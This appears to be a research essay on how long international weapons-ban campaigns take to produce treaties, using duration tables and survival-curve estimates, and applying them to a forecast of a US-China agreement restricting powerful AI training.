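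The three countries that tested are the only three of the 44 that never signed. Kimball's side can argue that signing restrained the others, but a sceptic can answer that the states that wanted to test didn't sign.

The sceptic can also point out that the two biggest testers stopped before negotiations began, so the treaty cannot have caused them to stop. They could also do without further tests because they had data from hundreds of past explosions and could check their weapons with computer simulations. Rusten notes that American officials have certified every year since 1996 that the United States has no technical need to test, and that China would gain more than the United States or Russia from a return to testing.

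The treaty's supporters have better evidence in France and China. Both tested in 1996, during the talks, then stopped and signed. China had carried out far fewer tests than the superpowers and had more left to learn from testing, yet it has not openly tested for thirty years. The ban probably restrained China, and perhaps France.

The legal argument for calling the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty unfinished is that it binds signatories less firmly than it would bind full members. Signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and Rusten thinks this duty already forbids China, Russia and the United States to test. But a state can escape the duty by making clear that it will not ratify. The American statement of 2025 came close to doing so, and only the word "currently" leaves doubt about whether it did. A full member would have to give six months' notice before leaving, while a government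 with a moratorium can end it overnight, as Khrushchev did in 1961.

Nobody can send inspectors to find out whether China tested in 2020, as it is accused of doing, and the United States can cite its suspicion as a reason to test. In 1961, a three-year voluntary pause collapsed within weeks once one side resumed testing. The present pause is sturdier, because it has lasted ten times as long and has much better monitoring, but it also depends on voluntary promises.

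On balance, the full ban on nuclear tests is an unfinished case, not a failure. It is not yet in force, even with 179 ratifications, but the nuclear powers have in practice done most of what it would require and largely stopped testing decades ago. Forecasters should therefore estimate when governments will stop a dangerous activity separately from when a treaty will oblige them to stop.

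## The durations side by side

On the campaign clock, diplomats took three years and four months to finish the germ weapons treaty, the fastest of the seven, and more than 42 years to finish the full ban on nuclear tests, the slowest. The table lists the treaties from fastest to slowest on this clock and gives three other measures of how long each took.

| Treaty | First proposal to adoption | Campaign to adoption | Formal talks to signature | Adoption to entry into force | Leading-power test |
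|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 9½ years | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Cluster munitions | almost 34 years | 4½ years | 1 year 10 months | 2 years 2 months | No |
| Landmines | almost 40 years | just under 5 years | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 5 months | No |
| Blinding lasers | 21 years | 9 years | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 9 months | Yes |
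| Partial test ban | 9 years 4 months | 9 years 4 months | 4 years 9 months | 11 weeks | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 30 years | 24 years | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 8 months | Yes |
| Full test ban | 42 years 5 months | 42 years 5 months | 2 years 8 months | none after 30 years | No |
| **Median** | 30 years | 9 years | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 9 months | |
| **Mean** | 27 years | 14 years | 3 years 11 months | none yet | |
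| **Range** | 9 to 42 years | 3 to 42 years | 1 to 13 years | 11 weeks to over 30 years | |

Some of the starting dates are judgement calls. For germ and chemical weapons, the first proposals are the American and Soviet plans for general disarmament of 1962. For landmines, the first is the Red Cross draft of 1957, a generous choice because that draft only asked armies to chart their minefields. Counting only proposals for an outright ban would move the landmine start to 1992 and lower the median in that column from 30 years to 21.

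Formal talks begin with the first draft treaty or the first negotiating meeting. For the partial test ban, they began in October 1958, when the Geneva talks opened, although the final negotiations in Moscow took only ten days in July 1963. For lasers, the talks end when the protocol is adopted, because states join the CCW's protocols without signing them.

On the campaign clock, the median is nine years and the mean is fourteen. Most of the difference comes from the full test ban, without which the mean drops to nine years and the median to seven. With so few cases, one treaty can move the mean by five years, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

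We can calculate the median wait for entry into force but not the mean, because the full test ban is still not in force. Its wait is already the longest of the seven, so the median will stay the same whether the treaty becomes law next year or never. Statisticians can use unfinished cases for the same reason.

The median time from the start of a campaign to the treaty's entry into force is nine and a half years. Measuring to entry into force also removes most of the difference between the three quickest treaties. The landmine, germ weapon and cluster munition treaties all took between six years and five months and six years and eight months.

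The table also contains fewer than seven independent cases. The cluster munitions campaign copied the landmine campaign, and states adopted the laser ban at a conference they had called because of mines. The germ and gas campaigns began together, and both test bans go back to Nehru's speech. Anyone who treats the seven cases as independent will be too confident that nine years is typical.

### Which treaties look quick

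The cluster munitions treaty ranks second fastest when measured from the first campaign and fifth when measured from the first proposal. The landmine treaty drops from third to sixth. The partial test ban rises from fifth to first because organised pressure followed the first proposal almost immediately.

The germ weapons treaty is the fastest or second fastest on both measures, which makes it the most reliable example of a quick ban. The full test ban is the slowest on both, but once governments began writing it in 1994, they finished about as quickly as they had with germ weapons. Only the formal talks on gas were very long.

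Bennett concluded that most arms control treaties take decades to make. That fits the first-proposal column, where five of the seven took 21 years or more, but not the campaign column, where only two did.

### Studies that time only the talks

Political scientists have collected data on many more than seven agreements, but they usually start measuring late in the process. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a dataset of 170 agreements on several subjects that records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. They built it because scholars had hardly any systematic evidence on how states bargain over treaties.

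Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to study what makes negotiations longer, measuring each negotiation from the first written proposal to signature. Simonelli tested whether the length depended on the involvement of intergovernmental bodies such as the UN or of non-governmental groups, the number of states negotiating, and how long the agreement was meant to last.

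When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations took longer for security agreements but less time for agreements on other subjects. Perhaps international organisations end up proposing the security rules that no strong government wants to lead on, though the statistics can't show that. The seven treaties here can't be used to test the finding, because governments made the first proposal for six of them, and the Red Cross, which isn't an intergovernmental organisation, made the first one on landmines.

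An agreement's planned lifespan also affects how long it takes to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Governments bargain harder over terms that may bind them permanently. All seven treaties in the table are permanent, so they should have taken longer to negotiate than the average agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, began with a 25-year term.

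Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compared successful and unsuccessful arms control talks between 1945 and 2010. Modest goals helped governments reach agreements sooner, but those agreements were less likely to last. Nelson's example is the first deal between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, which was limited in scope and did not endure.

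Simonelli's measure is close to the formal talks column in the table, and the results are similar. The agreements in those data took 2.9 years on average. The seven weapons treaties averaged three years and eleven months, or about two and a half years without the chemical weapons treaty. So the weapons treaties took a long time because governments took years to start negotiating, not because the talks were unusually slow. The median wait between the start of the campaign and the start of formal talks was about four and a half years, longer than the median for the talks themselves.

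### Guest's forecast for an AI agreement

In 2023 research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest used figures like these to forecast an AI agreement that would include the United States and China, restrict the training of the most powerful AI systems, and check compliance. He thought the agreement might well be less formal than a treaty, so it is a little easier to reach than a binding rule.

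Guest collected average durations for five reference classes and weighted each class by how informative he thought it was. The last column below is the average duration multiplied by the weight.

| Reference class | Mean time (years) | Weight | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements covering key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
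| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **4.5** |

The last two classes come from Simonelli's data. The safeguards agreements under the NPT let international inspectors check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Guest left out poorer countries because they were less able to build a bomb.

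The safeguards class adds more to the weighted average than any other, and without it the average falls to 3.3 years. It also measures a different period, from the day a country joined the NPT to the day its inspection agreement took effect. The other four classes run from the start of talks or the first written proposal to signature. One reason to keep the safeguards class is that it is the only one made up entirely of inspection agreements, and Guest's AI deal would need inspections of some kind.

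Averages also don't show how much the pace depends on politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes American and Soviet talks as often slow in the 1970s and quicker as the Cold War ended.

Guest then adjusted the average to reach a final estimate of about four years, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lay between two and eight. He expected frightened governments to move faster than those in his reference classes, but thought they might stall while they learned which safety measures worked. He also warned that some agreements appeared in more than one class, which made the durations look less varied than they were.

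The four years run from an unusual starting point, which Guest called a "risk awareness moment". This is when officials and the public are concerned enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. He assumed that talks would follow within months.

Even given such alarm in both countries and a hard push by advocates, he put the chance of serious negotiations between the United States and China at only about 40 per cent. To get this, he multiplied two of his own judgements, a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to ask for and a 70 per cent chance that China would then negotiate seriously.

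He was more hopeful about what would follow signature, giving a 70 per cent chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or states would mostly be following it. Of the seven treaties in the table, only the partial test ban came into force that fast. The second outcome is easier to achieve, because states can follow a rule before it is in force, as most nuclear powers have done with the full test ban.

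### What the forecast leaves out

Guest's data leave out the time before formal negotiations, when governments and campaigners may already be making progress. He named this as one of two limits of the data. In the seven weapons cases, this earlier period was usually the longer part of the process.

His forecast deals with this by starting at the moment of alarm, which makes sense if alarm leads governments to open talks within months. The nuclear record is mixed. The superpowers finished a partial test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but they took more than four years to open talks after the fallout of 1954, which frightened people all over the world. His four-year forecast therefore covers only the last stage of the process. To say when an AI agreement might arrive, a forecaster would also have to estimate whether and when the alarm will come.

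The other limit was that Guest found no data on the share of proposed agreements that governments conclude, though he looked hard. He was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset on the question. For arms control, at least, this looks too pessimistic. The dataset accompanying Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where there are any. If the list is complete, anyone could calculate a success rate from it. Nelson's smaller dataset also includes failed talks.

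Trade agreements offer a comparison with clearer numbers. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, traced every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a trade agreement with selected partners between 1980 and 2020. Konken counted an attempt only if the governments had publicly announced it and held at least one formal round, and classed it as failed if they had not met for 18 months and had no plan to meet in the following year.

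By that definition, 46 per cent of the attempts failed, including 42 per cent of those by the United States and 50 per cent of those by Canada. The failed talks lasted at least 161 years in total. They often failed because governments or leaders' priorities changed. An earlier paper that also covered investment treaties, *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020), found that a third of the attempts it covered had failed.

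Trade talks differ from disarmament talks, so the 46 per cent figure can't be applied directly to AI. But if nearly half of formal tariff negotiations collapse, averages that include only signed agreements will make any new negotiation look more promising than it is. The four-year figure describes only how long negotiations take when they succeed.

Konken's figures also start late, since they leave out every proposal that never reached a formal round. Konken thinks the full set of proposals can't be known, because leaders float many ideas in conversation and then drop them. So Guest was right about the broader problem, even if he overlooked some data. Forecasters can hope to learn the success rate of formal talks, but not of all proposals.

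### Five treaties outside the list

The seven treaties were a selection, so here are five more, timed in the same way, to check whether their durations differ. Bennett's adoption dates for the first two are the dates on which states signed.

| Treaty | Campaign begins | Adopted | In force | Campaign clock | Leading-power test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | November 1957 | January 1967 | October 1967 | 9 years 2 months | Yes |
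| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 9 years 8 months | Yes |
| Environmental modification convention | August 1974 | December 1976 | October 1978 | 2 years 4 months | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty | October 2003 | April 2013 | December 2014 | 9½ years | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | April 2007 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 10 years 3 months | No |

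The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Its clock starts with a resolution calling for the peaceful use of space, which the UN General Assembly passed weeks after the first satellite launch. The NPT's clock starts with Ireland's proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union proposed the environmental modification convention, which outlaws attacking an enemy by changing the weather or other natural processes. The 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, and its clock starts with the international campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

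The median for these five is 9.5 years, almost the same as for the original seven. For all twelve, the median is 9.25 years and the mean is 11.5 years. Half of the twelve took between 9 and 10.25 years.

These durations agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several of the starting dates could reasonably be set earlier or later. Counting from December 1961, when the General Assembly unanimously backed Ireland's idea, would cut the NPT to six and a half years. Some campaigners were calling for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons long before 2007. Still, a forecaster who wants one number for a successful campaign can reasonably use nine years, with two and 42 as the extremes.

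The leading-power column is more striking. All seven treaties adopted up to 1995 passed the test, and all five adopted since have failed it. The median duration is a little over nine years in both groups, so the difference is in who joined rather than in how long the campaigns took.

Part of this comes from the choice of cases. The 1925 ban on using gas would not have fit the pattern, since the United States stayed out of it for fifty years. Neither would New START, the 2010 treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, though it bound only those two countries. The change still matters for AI because most proposals for a global AI rule assume that the United States and China will both accept it. The newest treaty on either list that two leading powers accepted is the laser ban, which required them to give up very little.

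### Signing without ratifying

Several of these treaties have many signatories that have not ratified them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) call the difference between signatures and ratifications the ratification gap. They measured it over two days at a research event in April 2026, using 128 agreements from a database at Uppsala University. The database covers arms control agreements since 1817, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

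A few agreements account for much of the gap between signing and ratification. The share of signatories that had not ratified was 28 per cent for the 2017 nuclear ban, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which had the largest number of such states, 33. The researchers also cite more recent UN records, which show 25 such states for the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 signatories, or 22 per cent, for the nuclear ban. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a gap of 100 per cent, but only because its negotiators designed it as a political agreement that the US Senate would not have to approve.

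The researchers then asked whether badly designed treaties had larger gaps. They compared agreements by the number of verification mechanisms, by whether they had compliance and dispute procedures, and by whether they had two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

Disagreement over inspections helped stretch the chemical weapons talks to 24 years, but inspections don't seem to put governments off ratifying once a text exists. This may partly be a selection effect, because a government that dislikes inspections can decline to sign, and its reluctance then doesn't show up as a delay between signing and ratifying.

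Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap, though their data could not test this and they relied on individual cases and earlier research. American presidents need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which the researchers call the highest bar among democracies. In China, they think, strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies matter more. Delay also raises the risk that the government that signed will lose office before it can ratify. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, which his predecessor's government had signed in 2013.

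The gap between signatures and ratifications is a poor guide to whether a treaty becomes law. The Outer Space Treaty has one of the largest gaps, yet it entered into force less than nine months after states signed it because it needed only five ratifications. The full test ban has a gap of under 5 per cent, but it is not in force because the few states that have not ratified include the United States, China and Russia, whose ratifications it needs.

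## Campaigns that have not produced a rule

Every duration so far comes from a campaign that ended in a treaty, which makes campaigns in general look faster than they are. A list of treaties leaves out campaigns that collapsed or are still going, and slow campaigns are the most likely to be missing. A campaign that began in 1993 would have been on the list since 1998 if it took five years, but will not appear until 2033 if it takes forty.

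Statisticians call this selection bias, the error of judging all attempts by the ones that succeeded. It matters a great deal for recent decades. Two of the seven treaties compared earlier came from campaigns that began after 1990, and both took about five years. In the same period, governments and campaigners began three other efforts that have not produced a binding rule: adding inspections to the germ weapons treaty (35 years so far), ending the production of nuclear bomb material (33 years) and banning autonomous weapons (13 years).

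### Autonomous weapons, from 2013 to the 2026 deadline

Advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to seek a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments took up the subject unusually quickly. By the end of that year, the CCW's members had asked their chairman to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

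After that the talks slowed down. The instructions that members gave the experts changed little in thirteen years:

| Decided in | What the CCW's members asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
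| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The official records for 2021 and 2023 are GGE on LAWS (2022) and CCW (2025). None of the four instructions commits anyone to a treaty.

The 2021 wording followed a failed attempt to open treaty talks. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules at the review conference that December. The experts got ten more days of meetings instead. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, thought the situation resembled the one that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. But in both cases a government had responded to the CCW's failure by offering to host treaty talks itself. Costa Rica and Austria held conferences on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but neither country turned its conference into treaty talks.

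In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW's members gave the experts until the 2026 review conference to draft elements of an instrument, with ten days of meetings a year. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized the members for committing themselves to a low level of ambition for three years. In 1996 Lloyd Axworthy had also set a deadline, for a landmine treaty, but he was inviting governments to a process that supporters of a ban controlled, whereas Guterres did not control the CCW.

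Russia also made the CCW's yearly meetings harder. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the delegates met informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting used a shortened format and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

The experts nevertheless produced a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group agreed on this description only provisionally, with no part of the text final until all of it was, but it partly answers Crootof's 2015 objection that states could not agree on which weapons they were discussing.

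Support for negotiating from this draft grew fast. In 2025, 39 CCW members judged the text ready for treaty talks (ICRC 2025). Over 40 states held that view when the experts met on 2 March 2026, and over 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined them (Varella 2026). But the experts' Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that same week that governments would realistically miss Guterres's deadline (Le Poidevin 2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September (see United Nations 2026 for the chairman's presentation), after cuts that treaty supporters blamed on the United States and Russia.

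### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal sessions all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

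*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed talks on a binding protocol that would finish by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, opponents had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. They had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, someone suggested a "framework protocol". Few people knew what that meant, because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

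During the night the majority gave up the protocol in stages, accepting first an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft on the screen at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference announced its agreement at half past four on Saturday 21 November.

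The experts will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

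They have a small point, since the experts' task has grown from possible measures in 2021 to a whole instrument in 2026. But the treaty's supporters gave up on a mandate to negotiate it, the one thing that would have moved the campaign to its next stage. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters feared leaving with nothing. In May 1996 the supporters of a landmine ban also left a CCW conference with much less than they wanted, and Canada announced its own meeting the same day. This treaty's supporters instead accepted two more years in a forum where either the United States or Russia can stop them again.

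### What each side wanted

Russia and the United States both argue that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, so no new treaty is needed. Russia also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reported. The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the March session it rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which suggests that it expects to use these weapons widely.

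Supporters of a treaty answer that the laws of war place duties on people and states, so a machine that decides whom to kill leaves a gap in accountability. They want to ban systems that cannot comply with those laws and regulate the rest. Some opponents object that terms such as "human control" don't appear in existing law. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether new safeguards would work, whatever words the old treaties use.

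Governments banned blinding lasers despite a similar dispute over existing law. But by then the United States had decided it did not need those weapons, and it has made no such decision about autonomous weapons.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. After America's, China's consent would matter most for any global AI rule. China told the expert group in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined such weapons very narrowly.

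Forecasters can easily overestimate support for a treaty, because the number of supporters falls as the commitment becomes more specific. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons. The campaign counts 130 that favour a binding treaty in principle. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it. By August, just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft.

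### Ways round the veto

The treaty's supporters have three ways to avoid a consensus decision to open talks. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any member propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. He must ask the other members for their views and, if a majority agrees, convene a negotiating conference open to every country. A majority is 65 of the 128 members, and 66 have said they are ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). That is only one more than needed, and a government that praises a draft in Geneva may still hesitate to support negotiations in a formal reply if Russia and the United States object. This route would probably get talks started, but those two countries could still block the protocol, because states would have to adopt it by consensus.

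Løvold thinks supporters now have to look outside the CCW. They could go to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the full nuclear test ban in 1996 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after consensus forums had failed to. In both cases negotiators already had a nearly complete treaty, but the draft on autonomous weapons is much less advanced.

The remaining option is a separate process like those for landmines and cluster munitions, with a willing host and rules that favour supporters. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue such a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. Both earlier processes took about 15 months from the host's invitation to a treaty that was adopted or ready to sign. A breakaway treaty would stop the campaign clock but almost certainly fail the leading-power test. Russia's neighbours, several of which have just left the landmine treaty, would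 probably also hesitate to join.

### Bomb material and weapons in space

Two older campaigns have stalled in another consensus forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In September 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty to stop countries producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea without a vote that December. The conference did not agree on a mandate until March 1995, and the mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that countries had already made. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, and the conference has never revived it.

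For several years China would discuss bomb material only if the conference also took up weapons in space, and the United States refused. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included both subjects, but Pakistan then prevented it from starting because a halt to production would lock in India's larger stock of material. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each announced that they no longer make such material for weapons, which means that much of the restraint has come about without the treaty, as with nuclear testing.

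The campaign to ban weapons in space began in August 1981, when the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against putting weapons of any kind in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. The Conference on Disarmament had a committee on the subject from 1985 to 1994, but it never had the power to negotiate. Russia and China offered a joint draft treaty in 2008 and a revised one in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance and that the draft left out missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which China had tested in 2007.

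Both efforts count as failed campaigns, although neither had a large public movement behind it. The germ weapons treaty, which governments finished in three years, had no such movement either. Counting it as a success means treating a sustained diplomatic push as a campaign, and the same standard has to apply to these two efforts.

### Submarines and bombers

Some rules were agreed but failed in war. In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before getting the ship's crew and passengers to safety. Germany accepted the same rule in 1936. But a submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection and was easy to destroy. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. CNAS says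 the rule failed because it was hard to follow in practice, which states discovered only once they were fighting.

The naval powers first wrote rules for submarines in a 1922 treaty that France would not ratify, and it took them about eight years to get such rules adopted. Measured from first campaign to adoption, that counts as a success, slightly faster than the typical one. A weakness of this measure is that it treats a treaty that militaries later ignore the same as one they obey.

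Early efforts to protect cities from bombing did not produce a treaty. Lawyers from six countries drafted rules in The Hague in 1923 that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government ratified them. Both sides held back from bombing cities in the first months of the Second World War, then began bombing them. In 1977, 54 years after the draft, governments banned treating a whole city as a single target.

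### Causes that never become campaigns

The campaign clock starts only when somebody organises a campaign, and often nobody does. *"Lost" Causes* (2014), by the American political scientist Charli Carpenter, examines why. Carpenter surveyed and interviewed people who work for human rights, humanitarian and arms control groups, and mapped the connections among those groups. A handful of well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, largely decide which problems the rest take up. Others follow when one of these organisations adopts a cause, and a cause they all decline usually stays obscure.

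Carpenter found that these gatekeepers consider how much harm a problem causes, but also whether a cause fits their mandate, which groups already support it, whether it might damage their credibility, and whether they can win. The book follows three causes. Campaigners for compensating civilians harmed in lawful attacks gained some support. Opponents of infant male circumcision could not get the main human rights groups to treat it as a violation.

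The other case, autonomous weapons, went from neglect to a campaign while Carpenter was studying it. A small group of scientists and philosophers had founded a committee on robot arms control in 2009, but the big organisations thought the subject too speculative. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the coalition launched five months later. The weapons had changed little in those months, which is good evidence for Carpenter's view that the gatekeepers matter.

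Even a complete list of campaigns, including the failures, would be biased towards success, because experienced organisations reject many of the causes they think they cannot win. The size of this bias is unknown, since rejected causes leave few records. It is probably smaller for rules that governments start themselves. Britain did not need anyone's approval to propose the germ weapons treaty, nor did Clinton to propose the treaty on bomb material.

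### Counting the campaigns that are still running

Leaving out unfinished campaigns makes the median time to a rule too short, and so does counting them as if they had ended today. The median for the seven finished campaigns is nine years. Counting the time spent so far on the four unfinished campaigns, which concern autonomous weapons, bomb material, space and germ weapons inspections, raises the median to 13.6 years. That is still too short, because each of the four will take longer than it has so far, if it ever finishes.

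A survival curve avoids both mistakes. It estimates the share of campaigns still without a rule after a given number of years, and it uses each unfinished campaign for exactly as long as anyone has watched it. The method takes four steps:

1. Line up all the campaigns by age, as if they had started on the same day.
2. Each time one produces a treaty, count how many had lasted that long without a rule, including the one that has just finished.
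3. Work out what share of those carried on without a treaty, and multiply the curve by that share.
4. When the count reaches the present age of an unfinished campaign, remove it from the count but leave the curve where it is.

The fourth step matters most. The autonomous weapons campaign counts as one more campaign with no treaty after 5, 10 and 13 years. We don't yet know whether it will have one by year 20, so it drops out of the count before then.

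The table applies these steps to the eleven campaigns, with the unfinished ones timed to 5 December 2026. The campaign for germ weapons inspections is timed from September 1991.

| Years since campaign began | Campaign | Number still in the count | Calculation | Share without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Germ weapons | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 4.5 | Cluster munitions | 10 | × 9/10 | 82% |
| 5.0 | Landmines | 9 | × 8/9 | 73% |
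| 9.0 | Blinding lasers | 8 | × 7/8 | 64% |
| 9.3 | Partial test ban | 7 | × 6/7 | 55% |
| 13.6 | Autonomous weapons (unfinished) | 6 | no change | 55% |
| 24.1 | Chemical weapons | 5 | × 4/5 | 44% |
| 33.2 | Bomb material (unfinished) | 4 | no change | 44% |
| 35.2 | Germ weapons inspections (unfinished) | 3 | no change | 44% |
| 42.4 | Full test ban | 2 | × 1/2 | 22% |
| 45.3 | Weapons in space (unfinished) | 1 | no change | 22% |

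The median is the point where the curve first falls to half or below, which is 24 years, the time it took to finish the chemical weapons treaty. Counting the unfinished campaigns therefore raises the median from 9 years to 24.

The full test ban counts as finished here because each campaign is measured only up to the treaty's adoption. If a treaty had to be in force to count, the test ban would be a fifth unfinished case. The median would stay at 24 years, but the curve would never fall below 44 per cent.

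### How fragile the 24 years is

After 9.3 years the curve stands at 55 per cent, so it only just misses the halfway mark, and nothing else finishes for almost fifteen years. One case more or less, or one different starting date, can move the median a long way:

| Change to the list | Median |
|---|---|
| Only the seven finished campaigns | 9 years |
| All eleven campaigns | 24 years |
| All eleven, with the gas talks timed from March 1980 instead of August 1968 | 12½ years |
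| All eleven, if states adopt a binding autonomous weapons protocol in November 2028 | 15½ years |
| Ten campaigns, without germ weapons inspections | anywhere from 9 to 24 years |
| Twelve, adding the failed cluster munitions proposals of 1974 | 24 years |
| Sixteen, adding the five further treaties timed earlier | 9½ years |

A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the median time across the eleven campaigns starts at about five years and has no upper limit, because too few campaigns are old enough to set one. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation assumes the campaigns are independent, and China linked two of them for years by demanding that space be discussed alongside bomb material.

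The method also assumes that an unfinished campaign has the same prospects as others that reached the same age. This is doubtful for abandoned campaigns, such as the 1974 proposals on cluster munitions. But the median is 24 years whether we treat that effort as stopping in 1980 or as never finishing.

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the 24-year median. Adding five more finished treaties brings the median back to about where it started. But all five are successes, and nobody searched equally hard for failures, so the longer list restores some of the bias that the curve was meant to remove. It would take five more unfinished campaigns, each over ten years old, to raise the longer list's median back to 24 years.

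Campaigns that have not produced a rule don't look hard to find. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty on radiological weapons in 1979, but states never concluded it. Since the late 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons have sought a binding promise that nobody will use such weapons against them. The UN General Assembly first backed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons in 1974. Kreps's dataset of proposed arms control agreements would be the natural place to look for the rest. Until somebody searches for them, 24 years is a reasonable estimate of the median but a poor one to quote without its range.

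The share of campaigns that succeed within ten years depends less on dates. Five of the eleven campaigns did, or 45 per cent. A forecaster who counted only finished treaties would get five of seven, or 71 per cent. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 77 per cent.

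## Why some rules came quickly and others did not

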